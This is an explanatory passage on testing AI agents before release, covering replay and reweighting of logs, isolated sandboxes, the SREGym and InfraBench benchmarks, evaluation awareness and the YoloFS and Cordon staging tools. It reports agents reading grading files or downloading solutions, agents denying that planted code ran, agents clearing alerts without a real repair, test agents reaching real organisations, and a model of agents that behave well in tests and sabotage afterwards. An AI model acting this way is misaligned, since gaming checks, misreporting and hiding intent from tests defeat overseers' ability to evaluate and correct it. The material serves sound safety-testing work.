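Nous replaced the rules after the trial. The shadow record could not show whether the agents would look for another unsafe route once Nous began blocking their calls.

Shadow mode is good at finding false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker that looks for repetitive, possibly fabricated text in an agent's output. On its first live run, it flagged a star-rating field that is supposed to repeat, a mistake that would have recurred every day. The developers fixed it that day, and the checker then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. With so few days, false alarms could still occur on as many as 11% of days. The lack of alarms is also no evidence that the checker would catch a real fabrication. Someone would have to plant one to test that.

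Both trials tested a checker, which makes one decision about each call or output. A whole agent's record is harder to use because each of the agent's decisions can change the next situation. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation. In a shadow comparison, the employee's choice isn't always right, so the reviewer should see the agent's action and the employee's in random order and judge each by its likely result.

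### Estimating results from old logs

A developer can use replay to count false claims in an agent's responses, but not to find out whether a customer would have complained two days later. The old agent's logs record such outcomes, but only for the actions it took. If the old agent sometimes chose differently in similar situations, the developer can give more weight to the records in which it did what the new agent would do.

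Suppose there are n records. In record i, x<sub>i</sub> is the situation, a<sub>i</sub> is the old agent's action and y<sub>i</sub> is the result. Let μ(a | x) be the probability that the old agent takes action a in situation x, and let π(a | x) be the same probability for the new agent. The estimated average result for the new agent is:

**V(π) = (1/n) × Σ<sub>i</sub> [π(a<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) / μ(a<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>)] × y<sub>i</sub>**

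For example, an old support agent handled 1,000 similar requests, choosing at random to answer 80% itself and pass 20% to a specialist. The new agent would answer 30% itself and pass 70% to a specialist.

| Action | Records | Complaints | Weight of each record | Weighted complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the request | 800 | 240 | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 | 90 |
| Pass it to a specialist | 200 | 20 | 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 | 70 |

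The weighted total is 160 complaints per 1,000 requests, so the estimated complaint rate falls from 26% to 16%. This estimate depends heavily on the 200 requests that went to a specialist. Five more complaints among them would raise the estimate by 1.75 percentage points. By a standard measure, the 1,000 weighted records are only about as informative as 390 records of the new agent's own work.

Suppose the new agent also closes the customer's account in 5% of cases, which the old agent never did. It answers 25% of requests itself and still passes on 70%. For closing an account, μ is zero, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. But no record contains that action, so the calculation never performs that division. It gives 75 weighted complaints from the answered requests and 70 from those passed on, and the estimated complaint rate drops to 14.5%. The new agent appears to have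 improved because 5% of its actions are missing from the estimate. If every closed account led to a complaint, the true rate would be 19.5%.

Averaging the weights can reveal this error, since the average should be about 1 but here is 0.95. The missing 0.05 is the share of the new agent's actions that the logs can't cover. A developer can then report a range of 14.5% to 19.5% instead of a single figure, or test the new action in some other way.

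The same difficulty arises whenever the old system always made the same choice in a given situation, as a set of fixed rules does, because its logs contain no alternatives to reweight. Records of people's decisions do contain alternatives, but may leave out the reasons for them. If employees sent the specialist requests from customers who sounded angry on the phone, and the log doesn't mention the anger, the estimate will attribute complaints to the specialist that those customers would have made anyway.

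Long tasks are another obstacle, because the weight of a whole task is the product of the ratios at every step. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, that record gets a weight of 1,024, and a few records can determine the estimate. An agent that writes its own commands also has almost unlimited possible actions, so the logs would lack nearly every exact command. Reweighting therefore works best for a repeated choice between a few options, such as whether to answer or pass on a request.

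Training an agent on old logs has a related weakness. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that such training removes the danger of learning by trial on a live system, but the agent may behave unpredictably in situations the logs don't cover.

### When the inputs change after release

The accuracy of a forecast from past records depends on users continuing to ask for the same mix of tasks. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 of every 100 database repairs and 1 of every 10,000 other tasks. If database repairs are 1% of its work, the overall rate is about 20 per 100,000 tasks. If users like the new agent and database repairs grow to 5% of its work, the rate rises to about 60 per 100,000, although the agent hasn't changed. A developer who reports a separate rate for each kind of task can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes.

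This doesn't help with tasks that are entirely new. If the old agent couldn't book flights, its records will contain few requests to change a booking. Users may also supervise the agent less as they come to trust it, just as Anthropic's more experienced users approved more actions automatically. News events, seasons and newly connected tools also change the agent's inputs.

In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, differences between old and new conversations caused smaller errors than the simulation itself. But the four releases were similar models in the same product, and Williams and colleagues caution that the result may not hold after a sudden increase in a model's capabilities. They also found that the rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week within one release than between successive releases, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They suggest sampling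 from the most recent weeks, though this covers fewer seasonal patterns.

Shadow mode picks up such changes sooner, but its inputs still come from people interacting with the old system. We can see how people treat the new agent only once they can use it. For features that directly influence what users do, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends a limited release with close monitoring and stopping conditions that the organisation sets in advance. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures will appear only under the full range of real use. She describes how to find them after release by having a reasoning model examine how users respond to the agent.

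### Who has access to the records

A company that runs an agent can replay its own records or try a new agent in shadow mode, even if it bought the model. Reweighting also requires the old agent's action probabilities. Few companies record these, but they could estimate them by running the old agent many times on the same inputs.

Outside auditors usually have no records to work with. Conversations with an AI model can contain medical, financial and personal details, and turning them into test cases doesn't make them less private. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a test of agents for public services, therefore uses four invented scenarios instead of a municipality's files.

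One public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private records. The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time.

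An auditor usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The paper also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. The grader was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models, but auditors could repeat the comparison with a different grader.

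WildChat is much less useful for judging agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain only one or two user messages, and few resemble long tasks with tools. For the six behaviours most closely related to agents' work, such as inventing tool results, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. An auditor could use WildChat to compare how chatbots behave, but would need a company with suitable records to cooperate in order to forecast how often a coding agent will cause harm.

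## Building and using an isolated test environment

In an isolated environment, the agent's writes go through, the system reacts, and the agent has to continue from the result. Testers can't see these effects in shadow mode, because the harness blocks every write. An isolated environment requires a second system, which someone must keep separate from the real one but similar enough for the results to be useful.

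### What execution shows that a preview can't

Much business software reacts to one change by making others. *World of Workflows* (2026) is a benchmark built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment and staff requests. It contains 55 workflows and about 4,800 business rules that run automatically when certain conditions are met. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. The first assignment triggers a workflow that lowers the employee's clearance level. The lower level triggers another workflow, and the employee's existing equipment now breaks a rule. The agent sees only success messages, and a preview of the assignment alone would show nothing wrong.

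*Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) calls this chain reaction a cascade and notes that a single action can set off dozens of rules across several tables. Some rules run in the background after the write, so a tester who checks the database one second later may miss their effects. Each company also configures its own rules, so an action harmless in the vendor's demonstration copy may start a cascade in a customer's copy.

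Some failures depend on timing. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that repair online services, includes a failure that continues after its cause is gone. The benchmark sets a hotel booking service to give up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, sends it 3,000 requests a second, and briefly overloads the processor. The delayed requests time out, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the processor has recovered. An agent could cause the same collapse by shortening a timeout, and a preview of that change would show only that the new setting is valid.

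Execution also shows how an agent handles errors. Suppose an agent requests a refund, the payment service carries it out, and the network loses the reply. If the agent tries again without first looking up the payment, it refunds the customer twice. A preview of the first refund would not reveal this mistake, because the agent makes it only after the reply is lost.

### Where to draw the boundary

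| Boundary | What it provides | Reasons to choose it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Rules on which files and addresses one program can reach | Starts at once and costs almost nothing | The files within reach are usually the real ones |
| Container | A separate file system and an optional network, on the host's own kernel (the core of its operating system) | Starts in seconds, so many runs are cheap | A flaw in the kernel could let the agent out |
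| Virtual machine | A complete operating system on simulated hardware | Separates more strongly, and lets the agent change the operating system | Starts more slowly and uses more memory |
| Separate cloud account | Its own servers, permissions and bill | Lets the agent use the cloud provider's real interface | Costs money, and often has internet access by default |
| Separate physical machines | Real hardware | Allows tests of power controls and other hardware functions | Expensive and slow to reset |

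The test environment's boundary has to enclose every place where the action takes effect. A container keeps file changes inside it, but if the agent has network access and a live key for a cloud provider, a call that deletes a server will delete the real one. Such an agent needs a separate cloud account for testing, regardless of what it runs in.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of isolated environment for its 12 tasks in managing computer infrastructure. One task, a database recovery, runs in a container, seven use groups of virtual machines, and four use physical machines. A container wouldn't suit every task, because it has no power supply to switch back on, and a single process can't reproduce a fault that depends on data held by other machines.

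A container without network access is usually enough for testing an ordinary file edit. If the agent will run untrusted code or may attack its environment, a virtual machine is worth the slower start because it provides stronger isolation.

### Filling the copy with data

A tester can fill the environment with a full copy of the live data, a masked copy or invented data. A full copy contains the old errors and odd records that cause trouble in practice, but it also lets an untested agent read personal details and any stored passwords. Masking replaces names, addresses and account numbers with invented ones, and it has to do so consistently so that an invoice still points to the right customer. Invented data raises no privacy problem but includes only the oddities that its author thought of.

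Invented data can hide a mistake such as the use of `OR` in place of `AND` in the statement that deletes trial accounts. Suppose someone fills the copy with 50 trial accounts, all idle for over a year, and 50 paying customers who logged in last week. The trial accounts and the idle accounts are then the same 50, so both versions of the statement delete the same rows and the faulty one passes. Adding one active trial account would expose the error, because only the faulty version would delete it.

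A small sample of real data can have the same weakness. If one account in 10,000 has an unusual feature that breaks the agent's script, a random sample of 1,000 accounts will contain no such account about 90% of the time. Testers can improve the sample by adding records that caused past incidents.

Business software vendors sell ready-made test copies of a customer's set-up. Salesforce's marketing page *6 Ways Sandboxes Prepare Your Agentforce for the Real World* recommends trying the company's agents in such a copy, with real customer data and the full load of production traffic. It gives no evidence of how much this testing helps. Testing under full load is sound advice, but a company that uses real customer data should first decide which personal records the agent needs.

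### Test-only credentials and stand-in services

The agent in the copy should have the same permissions as the live agent but use separate accounts, whose passwords and keys the live system rejects. This makes it harder for the agent to do damage outside the copy if the boundary fails. Copied configuration files often still contain live keys, so someone has to find and replace them.

These precautions matter most in a security assessment, where testers attack the agent to see whether it obeys. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* points out that an agent under attack will really call the tool or send the email that the attacker asks for. AWS recommends keeping test credentials in a secure vault and replacing them after each round of testing, because they can end up in logs and reports. It also recommends giving the test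 agent a separate memory, so that text planted in an attack doesn't stay in the live agent's memory and influence how it treats real users.

Before the assessment, the testers should list which tools and data stores they may attack and which are off limits. If several agents work together, AWS advises testing the communication between them before testing the whole system, because a misplaced permission is easier to find between two agents than among ten.

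The copy also needs replacements for outside services. The provider's own test version is usually the best choice, because the provider maintains it, but many services don't have one. Recorded replies are accurate but cover only calls that someone has made before. A stand-in program can answer any call its author anticipated. It should save changes from earlier calls, so that an agent can look up a customer it has created, and it should log everything it receives. In the deletion example, a stand-in mail server connected to the program that sends farewell emails would receive all 14,212 of them, whereas the preview that rolled back the deletion could not show any.

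### Checking that the isolation holds

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that tests they had believed to be isolated had reached real organisations (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency). Someone therefore has to check that the test environment is isolated. An agent may have internet access even if it has been told it has none and a contractor has given the same assurance.

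A tester can check the boundary before each series of runs:

1. From inside the environment, run a fixed script that tries to reach an outside address, the live database and any neighbouring test environment. Every attempt should fail.
2. Run the same script from a machine that does have access. The attempts should succeed. If they don't, the script is broken and the failures in the first step prove nothing.
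3. Present the test credentials to the live system and confirm that it refuses them.
4. Send a harmless message to each outside service and confirm that it arrives at the stand-in.
5. Record network traffic from outside the environment, and stop the run automatically at the first unexpected connection.

The script tries only the routes its author knows about, so the fifth step has to continue throughout the run. According to NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests*, Anthropic said it could have done more to review its network logs and test transcripts. It also concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in. Developers have often treated test systems as less important than live ones, which makes little sense if the test is meant to find out whether an agent is dangerous.

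### Running the test and comparing the states

Once the boundary has passed its checks, the tester records the state of the copy, lets the agent work and records the state again. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes Thinkingbox, an environment that does this for 507 business cases, such as returns and insurance claims. For each case, its designers specify the correct final state of the database. A program compares the actual final state with the correct one field by field and lists every difference, including duplicate records and changes to unrelated records. The agent can reach the correct state by any route, so an unusual solution isn't marked as a failure.

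A pending action on a real system usually has no prepared answer to compare with, so the tester can run a second copy of the system in which the agent does nothing. Changes that appear in both copies, such as a nightly backup, were not caused by the agent. The tester should compare the copies after background rules have finished, and should include the stand-in services as well as the database.

Checking only the final state can also miss what happened along the way. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a simple data task in a folder containing a planted file with the same name as a standard Python module. A routine command could load this file by mistake. If loaded, the file ran harmless code that left a marker on the disk. Each of the 90 trials took place in a virtual machine without a network adapter, and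 a program outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files.

The planted code ran in 62 trials. In 10 of these, the agent later deleted or overwrote the marker, so a check for the original marker at the end of the trial would have missed that the code ran. In another trial, the code never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report at the marker's location, so a check for any file there would have raised a false alarm.

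The agents' reports were worse evidence than the files. In 49 of the 62 trials, the agent didn't mention the security problem in its final report. In three trials, the agent denied that the planted code had run, though in one of them it had run 19 times. A tester should therefore keep the record of changes where the agent can't write to it, and check the agent's summary against that record.

After the comparison, the tester destroys the copy and builds a new one, because leftovers from one run can help or hinder the next. An agent that finds a half-repaired database may appear more capable than it is. The reset has to include the agent's memory and the state of the stand-in services. (A system that can save and restore snapshots makes this much faster, and can also keep the tested result instead of discarding it.)

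### SREGym: repairing a service that keeps changing

Clark and colleagues built SREGym to test agents on the work of site reliability engineers, who keep online services running. In each of its 90 problems, a real application runs on a Kubernetes cluster with simulated customer traffic, and the benchmark introduces a fault, such as a wrong network port or a failing disk. The agent can read logs and measurements and run Kubernetes commands. It first submits a diagnosis, which a language model compares with the known cause, and then tries to repair the service. A program checks the repair against the live state of the system.

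The researchers ran every problem three times in a quiet environment and three times with noise, meaning short disturbances that have nothing to do with the fault. Every five minutes they added two of these, for example by restarting an unrelated program or dropping some network traffic. Each lasted two minutes. The table gives success rates without and with noise:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
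|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

Three of the four combinations lost about ten percentage points in diagnosis. Agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, which was sometimes noise, and to ignore later evidence. Testing in a copy of the service without noise would have overstated how well the agents understand a live one.

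Repair success fell less, mostly because the agents could see that a problem persisted and try again. After a wrong diagnosis, they still repaired the service in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the combination and the noise. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. A static record of the failure, such as a folder of saved logs, couldn't measure this recovery because it doesn't change when an agent attempts a repair.

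SREGym also shows how much a score depends on which failures the copy can reproduce. On 34 problems taken from older benchmarks, the three stronger combinations got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 58% to 64% of quiet runs. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, they did so in only 15% to 28%. One of the new problems, a disk that intermittently returns errors, can only be included if the environment simulates hardware faults. The agents blamed the application or its users, and none examined the disk.

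The results for the 13 new problems are imprecise. Claude Code succeeded in 11 of 39 quiet runs and 19 of 39 noisy ones, though there is no obvious reason noise would help. Chance probably explains much of that difference, so small differences between agents on these problems are weak evidence that one is better.

Clark and colleagues also warn against faults that an agent can remove without repairing anything. In two older benchmarks, the programs that cause the faults run as visible parts of the cluster, so an agent can find them and switch them off. In one of the two, 8 of 18 repair problems count as solved if the agent keeps restarting programs until the alert clears. SREGym hides its fault programs from the agent, and its final check examines the service instead of the alert.

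### InfraBench: what remains after the repair

Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of agent and model on their 12 tasks, with three attempts per task, each in a freshly built environment. The agents had full administrator rights and usually had 30 minutes. A program then checked whether the system worked and, for some tasks, whether the repair survived a restart or whether the agent had cleaned up.

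The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on immediate function, 80.9% of those on durability and 38.9% of those on cleanup. A test that stopped when the service came back would have measured only the first. However, the cleanup checks come from only two tasks. In one, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, agents had to restore trust between a rebuilt server and a central registry and then close the incident. They passed 1 of the 54 cleanup checks there, because nearly all the agents left the incident marked as open.

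One of the tasks shows that inspecting a system can damage it. Some of a database's recent changes were in a write-ahead log, a separate file that holds changes until the database merges them into its main file. Opening the database before copying the log can make the database discard the evidence needed for recovery. In 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt included this kind of destructive diagnosis. An approval rule that treats opening a file as harmless would have allowed this, but a test run in a copy of the environment reveals the loss.

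Gao and colleagues also found a weakness in their own isolation. A language model reviewed the 16,511 recorded commands and flagged 27 as risky. Of these, 22 were attempts to inspect the grading system. Agents in one combination ran the grading script and read the score files, and agents in another downloaded the published solution. The researchers had kept the grading instructions out of the agent's prompt, but agents could still access some of the grading material. A benchmark therefore needs a second boundary, between the agent and the grader, which testers should check in the same way as the first.

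### Copies that are too clean or too permissive

A copy doesn't have to match the real system everywhere, only in the parts that affect the action under test. Five parts often cause a test to pass when it should fail:

| Part | In the copy | In the live system | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data volume | An update locks a table of 10,000 rows for 2 seconds | At the same speed, 40 million rows take over 2 hours, and customers have to wait | Test at full size, or time several sizes and extrapolate |
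| Permissions | The agent has administrator rights and completes all five steps | The live system refuses step 4, leaving the change half finished | Give the test account the live agent's permissions |
| Failures | Every call succeeds | The network loses a reply, and the agent pays an invoice twice | Have the stand-in carry out some calls and withhold the reply |
| Other users | The agent works alone | A colleague edits a record after the agent has read it, and the agent overwrites the edit | Run scripted users at the same time |
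| Outside services | The stand-in accepts every request | The email provider suspends the account after 500 messages in a minute | Copy the limits and refusals from the provider's documentation and past logs |

An isolated copy can also be so strict that it hides unsafe behavior. In a container without network access, an agent that tries to upload a customer list to a stranger gets an error, so it seems safe to a tester who checks only the final state. The test should therefore record what the agent attempted and count the attempt as a failure even though it was blocked.

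Parts missing from the test environment can also change the agent's behaviour. Yang, Lu and colleagues caution that the lack of a network and the small set of installed software may have affected how their agents approached the task. An agent that can't download the usual library may write its own code instead, so the tester ends up evaluating code that the live agent wouldn't have written.

Developers can measure how closely a copy matches the live system by repeating in the copy a few actions whose live results they already know. If last month's price update triggered 37 changes in the live system but triggers only 12 in the copy, the copy is missing some rules. Past incidents are especially useful for this, because a copy that doesn't reproduce the harm from a known harmful action isn't ready to test new actions.

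### When the agent recognises the test

Even a perfect copy of the real environment may give misleading results if the agent behaves differently because it believes it is being tested. This belief, correct or not, is called evaluation awareness. In OpenAI's replay study, GPT-5.2 labelled almost all traditional tests as evaluations.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes when this would make testing useless. Suppose a strategic AI, one that consistently chooses actions that serve its goals, can tell tests from deployment and cares only about what happens in deployment. If it wants to do something its developers would forbid, its best plan is to behave perfectly in every test and misbehave afterwards. A good AI would produce the same test results, so the developers couldn't use them to tell which kind they have.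 The paper compares this with the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. The cars had no intentions, so the argument also applies to an AI that merely behaves as if it were strategic.

All three conditions have to hold, and each of them may fail.

**The AI may not be strategic.** An agent that deletes a home directory because it misread a tilde isn't hiding anything, and it will probably make the same mistake in a test. Such mistakes were common in the reports of file misuse, so testing for them is still worthwhile. Tests can also show what an agent is able to do, since it can't fake success at a task it can't do. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, because a strategic agent might fail on purpose.

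**The AI may be unable to recognise the test.** Kovařík and colleagues use a simple model of this case, in which a coding agent must pass N tests before release and developers reject it if they catch it sabotaging even one. The agent can't tell tests from real work, so it has to choose a single probability p of sabotage for both. It passes all the tests with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, and its expected gain after release is proportional to p. Its overall expected gain is therefore proportional to (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> × p, which is largest at p = 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 tests, the agent does best to sabotage about one task in 1,000. Testing then catches most such agents, and the 37% that pass each sabotage about 10 of their first 10,000 real tasks.

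This result assumes that the agent gains nothing from honest work after release. If it values an honest task more than about a thousandth as much as a sabotaged one, then under the same model it should never sabotage anything, because the risk of losing its release is too great.

Partial recognition is much worse for the tester. Suppose 1 in 100 real tasks contains a sign that could never appear in a test, such as a news event from after the test was written. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees such a sign will pass every test, however many are run, and then sabotage about 100 of the 10,000 real tasks. These models are deliberately simple, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as predictions. But the models show that making tests more realistic can matter more than adding more of them.

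**The AI may care about what happens in the test.** The InfraBench agents that read the grading files did so during a test, where the testers could catch them. They acted as if the score mattered. An agent that cared only about deployment would have no reason to do this except to pass the test. Current agents may often care about the score itself, but nobody can infer from their cheating how they would behave once released.

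More capable AI will help developers build realistic tests but will also be better at spotting them, and it isn't clear which effect will be larger. Some researchers expect that developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real work, or will be able to detect deception inside the model. Others expect testing to fail completely against a far more capable AI and worry that testing creates false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues consider both views unproven.

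An agent may recognize an isolated environment as a test because the network is missing, every customer has an address at `example.com`, or the server is called `test-db-2`. To avoid this, the tester can use realistic names and addresses and have the stand-in mail server catch every message. But if the boundary fails, messages to realistic addresses could reach real customers, so it is even more important to check the boundary first.

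### Measuring suspicion of a test

In several studies from 2026, agents said they suspected a test. One agent in the module study described its task as a benchmark for resisting a trap. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) gave a series of questions to AI characters with different personalities. A character designed to be wary of exploitation remarked on the "lightning round" of scenarios and later guessed that the evaluator was checking whether its advice stayed consistent. Its suspicion grew during the session, which was one long conversation. The researchers ran each question only once per character and call the result illustrative. The result suggests that testers should start a new session for each task and measure awareness separately for each set of instructions, since the same model may be more suspicious in one role than another.

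The easiest way to measure awareness is to search the agent's transcripts for remarks about being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) scores such remarks on a graded scale. A hedged comment that something might be a test counts, but a comment that is confident or considers the test's purpose scores higher. The word "test" alone doesn't always count, which is important for coding agents because they often write about software tests.

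*Propensity Inference* (2026) used a language model to scan a random sample of transcripts for signs that the agent suspected it was being tested. Knowing that it was in a sandbox didn't count as suspicion if the instructions had already said so. The researchers then read the flagged transcripts and found that every one from a model other than Claude was a false alarm or ambiguous. A tester who relied on the automatic count would have reported awareness in models that had shown no clear sign of it.

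Asking the agent directly whether it is being tested creates a different problem, because the question can influence the answer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) repeated a test of criminal instructions ten times with each of four models and asked them whether they were in an evaluation or in deployment. GPT-5.2 answered "evaluation" seven times and was unsure three times. However, the transcripts showed models treating the question as a sign of a test, so their answers can't be used to infer what they believed in the original experiment, where nobody had asked.

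Transcripts also don't show that a model is aware of being tested unless the model says so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) is about this unstated awareness. Models differ in how much of their reasoning they show, so one that never mentions a test may just be showing less of its reasoning.

A tester can check whether signs of a test change an agent's behaviour, without relying on what the agent says, by running the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs and one with as few as possible. If, for example, the agent deletes files without approval in 2 of 100 obvious tests and 15 of 100 realistic ones, the signs are probably changing its behaviour, and the lower figure is a poor guide to real use. Equal rates are harder to interpret, because the agent may have ignored the signs or recognised both versions as tests.

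## Running an action on a staged copy before committing it

After a test in an isolated environment, the tester destroys the copy and the agent has to do the work again on the live system. The second attempt may turn out differently if the agent picks another command or the live data contains something the copy lacked. Staged execution avoids the second attempt by running the action once against the real data and writing its changes to a private layer that other users and programs don't see. Someone then reviews the changes and commits or discards them.

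Staged execution starts from the live state, as a dry run does, so nobody has to fill a copy with realistic data. It also executes the action, as an isolated environment does, so it shows effects that a preview may leave out. The reviewer looks at the resulting changes, and the commit applies those same changes to the live data without running the action again.

The method covers only the changes that the private layer can hold. Files are the easiest case.

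### A malicious build in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of file misuse, also built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that stages an agent's changes. It sits between the agent and the ordinary filesystem, and the harness runs every command through it. YoloFS therefore stages a deletion whether the agent uses `rm` or a line of Python.

In their example, an agent runs `cargo build`, a routine command that compiles a program. One of the program's outside packages is malicious. Its build script tries to read the user's SSH key, which can give access to other computers, and to change the user's shell settings.

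1. The agent runs the build without asking for approval of the command, whose text would have told the user nothing useful.
2. The script tries to read the SSH key. Nobody can undo a read, so YoloFS pauses the script and asks the user about this particular file. The user refuses.
3. The script changes the shell settings. YoloFS stores the new version in the private layer and leaves the real file alone.
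4. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed and which read the user refused.
5. The agent recognises the attack, returns to the snapshot from before the build and tries a different package.
6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them.

Throughout the session, the agent sees the real files with its staged changes on top, so each command starts from the results of the previous one. This doesn't happen in a series of separate dry runs.

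In YoloFS, returning to a snapshot doesn't erase what came after it. The user can still inspect the attack that the agent undid, and the agent can return to the later state if undoing was a mistake. Only the user can commit changes, and YoloFS rejects any attempt by the agent to approve its own requests or change the access rules.

Git, the version control system that most programmers already use, can't replace this. It only tracks files inside one project, and it misses any that the user has told it to ignore, which often include the sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

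YoloFS stages only changes to files. If the build script sent the program's source code to a stranger, the transfer would happen immediately and no snapshot could reverse it. A harness that uses YoloFS therefore needs separate limits on network access.

### Which hidden effects the agent noticed

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Some commands were readable scripts, some hid the damage behind several layers of other scripts, and three were compiled programs without source code. The agent was Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, and nobody told it to look for damage.

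Without YoloFS, the agent became suspicious of one command and asked the user about it. The other ten commands caused damage. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and restored the earlier snapshot in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one of these, it found it odd that a code style checker had deleted two files, so it restored the snapshot.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, an installer overwrote two configuration files, and a repair tool reset the project's settings. All three changes resembled what the command was supposed to do, so a list of changed files didn't help the agent recognize the damage. The damage was still only in the private layer, and the user could have rejected it.

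The study didn't test whether users would reject it. A person reviewing a long session might also accept a changed configuration file after an installation. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which the researchers chose to make unexpected effects easier to spot. Two deleted files are obvious in a project that small but could easily be missed among the thousands of files that a large build creates, so 8 out of 11 is probably better than the result would be in larger projects.

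The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, to check that staging didn't interfere with ordinary work. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it stopped to ask the user's permission an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 times without it. The lower figure excludes the final review because the agent doesn't wait for it, so some of the user's effort moves from the middle of the session to the end, where one review can cover many commands.

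### Holding back messages as well as files

Cordon, the system built by Chen and colleagues, stages outside actions too. It treats a whole task as one transaction, which passes through three phases:

- **Prepare.** Commands run on a private version of the workspace. Emails, chat messages and other outside actions go into a queue. Each entry records the recipient, the content and the earlier results that the content came from.
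- **Validate.** Cordon checks the file changes and the queued actions together against what the user currently wants, what the agent has permission to do and what the organisation's policy allows.
- **Commit.** If the check succeeds, Cordon moves the changes into the real workspace and releases the approved actions. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels whatever is still in the queue.

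Because Cordon records where content came from, it can handle the agent that finds an API key in the logs while investigating an outage. Cordon labels the log as containing a secret. When the agent summarises the log and drafts a message from the summary, Cordon links the summary to the log and the message to the summary. At validation, it can follow these links from the message back to the key and determine that the chat channel isn't authorised to receive the key.

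A check that looks at each call separately can't follow these links. A filter on outgoing text would stop the message if it contained the exact key, but could miss a key that the agent had encoded or rephrased. Cordon's rule is stricter than either and could also block a harmless message, such as a summary that says only "the database ran out of connections", because it comes from the same log. Someone has to decide whether such a summary is safe to send, and Cordon can hold it until they approve it.

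Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent committed the forbidden effect in every workflow, while Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit. They also wrote adapters that imitate existing defences, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output filters. These stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the effect had happened.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks. The researchers built the workflows themselves, around five kinds of harm that depend on how several steps fit together, which is what Cordon checks for. They also wrote the adapters, so the 14 doesn't measure any real product. An organisation would normally use several defences at once. The results are good evidence that checks on single calls can miss these harms, but they don't show how often such harms occur or how Cordon would do against an attacker who had studied it.

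Some of the 45 cases could be detected from a command's real effects, without following a chain of steps. In one, a helper command with an innocent description added a line to the user's SSH configuration. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed. YoloFS would also have staged both changes for review.

On samples from two ordinary benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it (90% with and 87.5% without on one, 100% both ways on the other). In the risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when the reviewer approved everything, including the wait for approval. When the reviewer rejected the risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds, mainly because those runs ended early, so Cordon shouldn't be expected to save time in ordinary work.

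### Restoring files and memory together

A snapshot of the files is enough if every command finishes and leaves nothing running. But many agents work with programs that stay open, such as a Python session or a test server, and these hold state in memory that a file snapshot doesn't capture.

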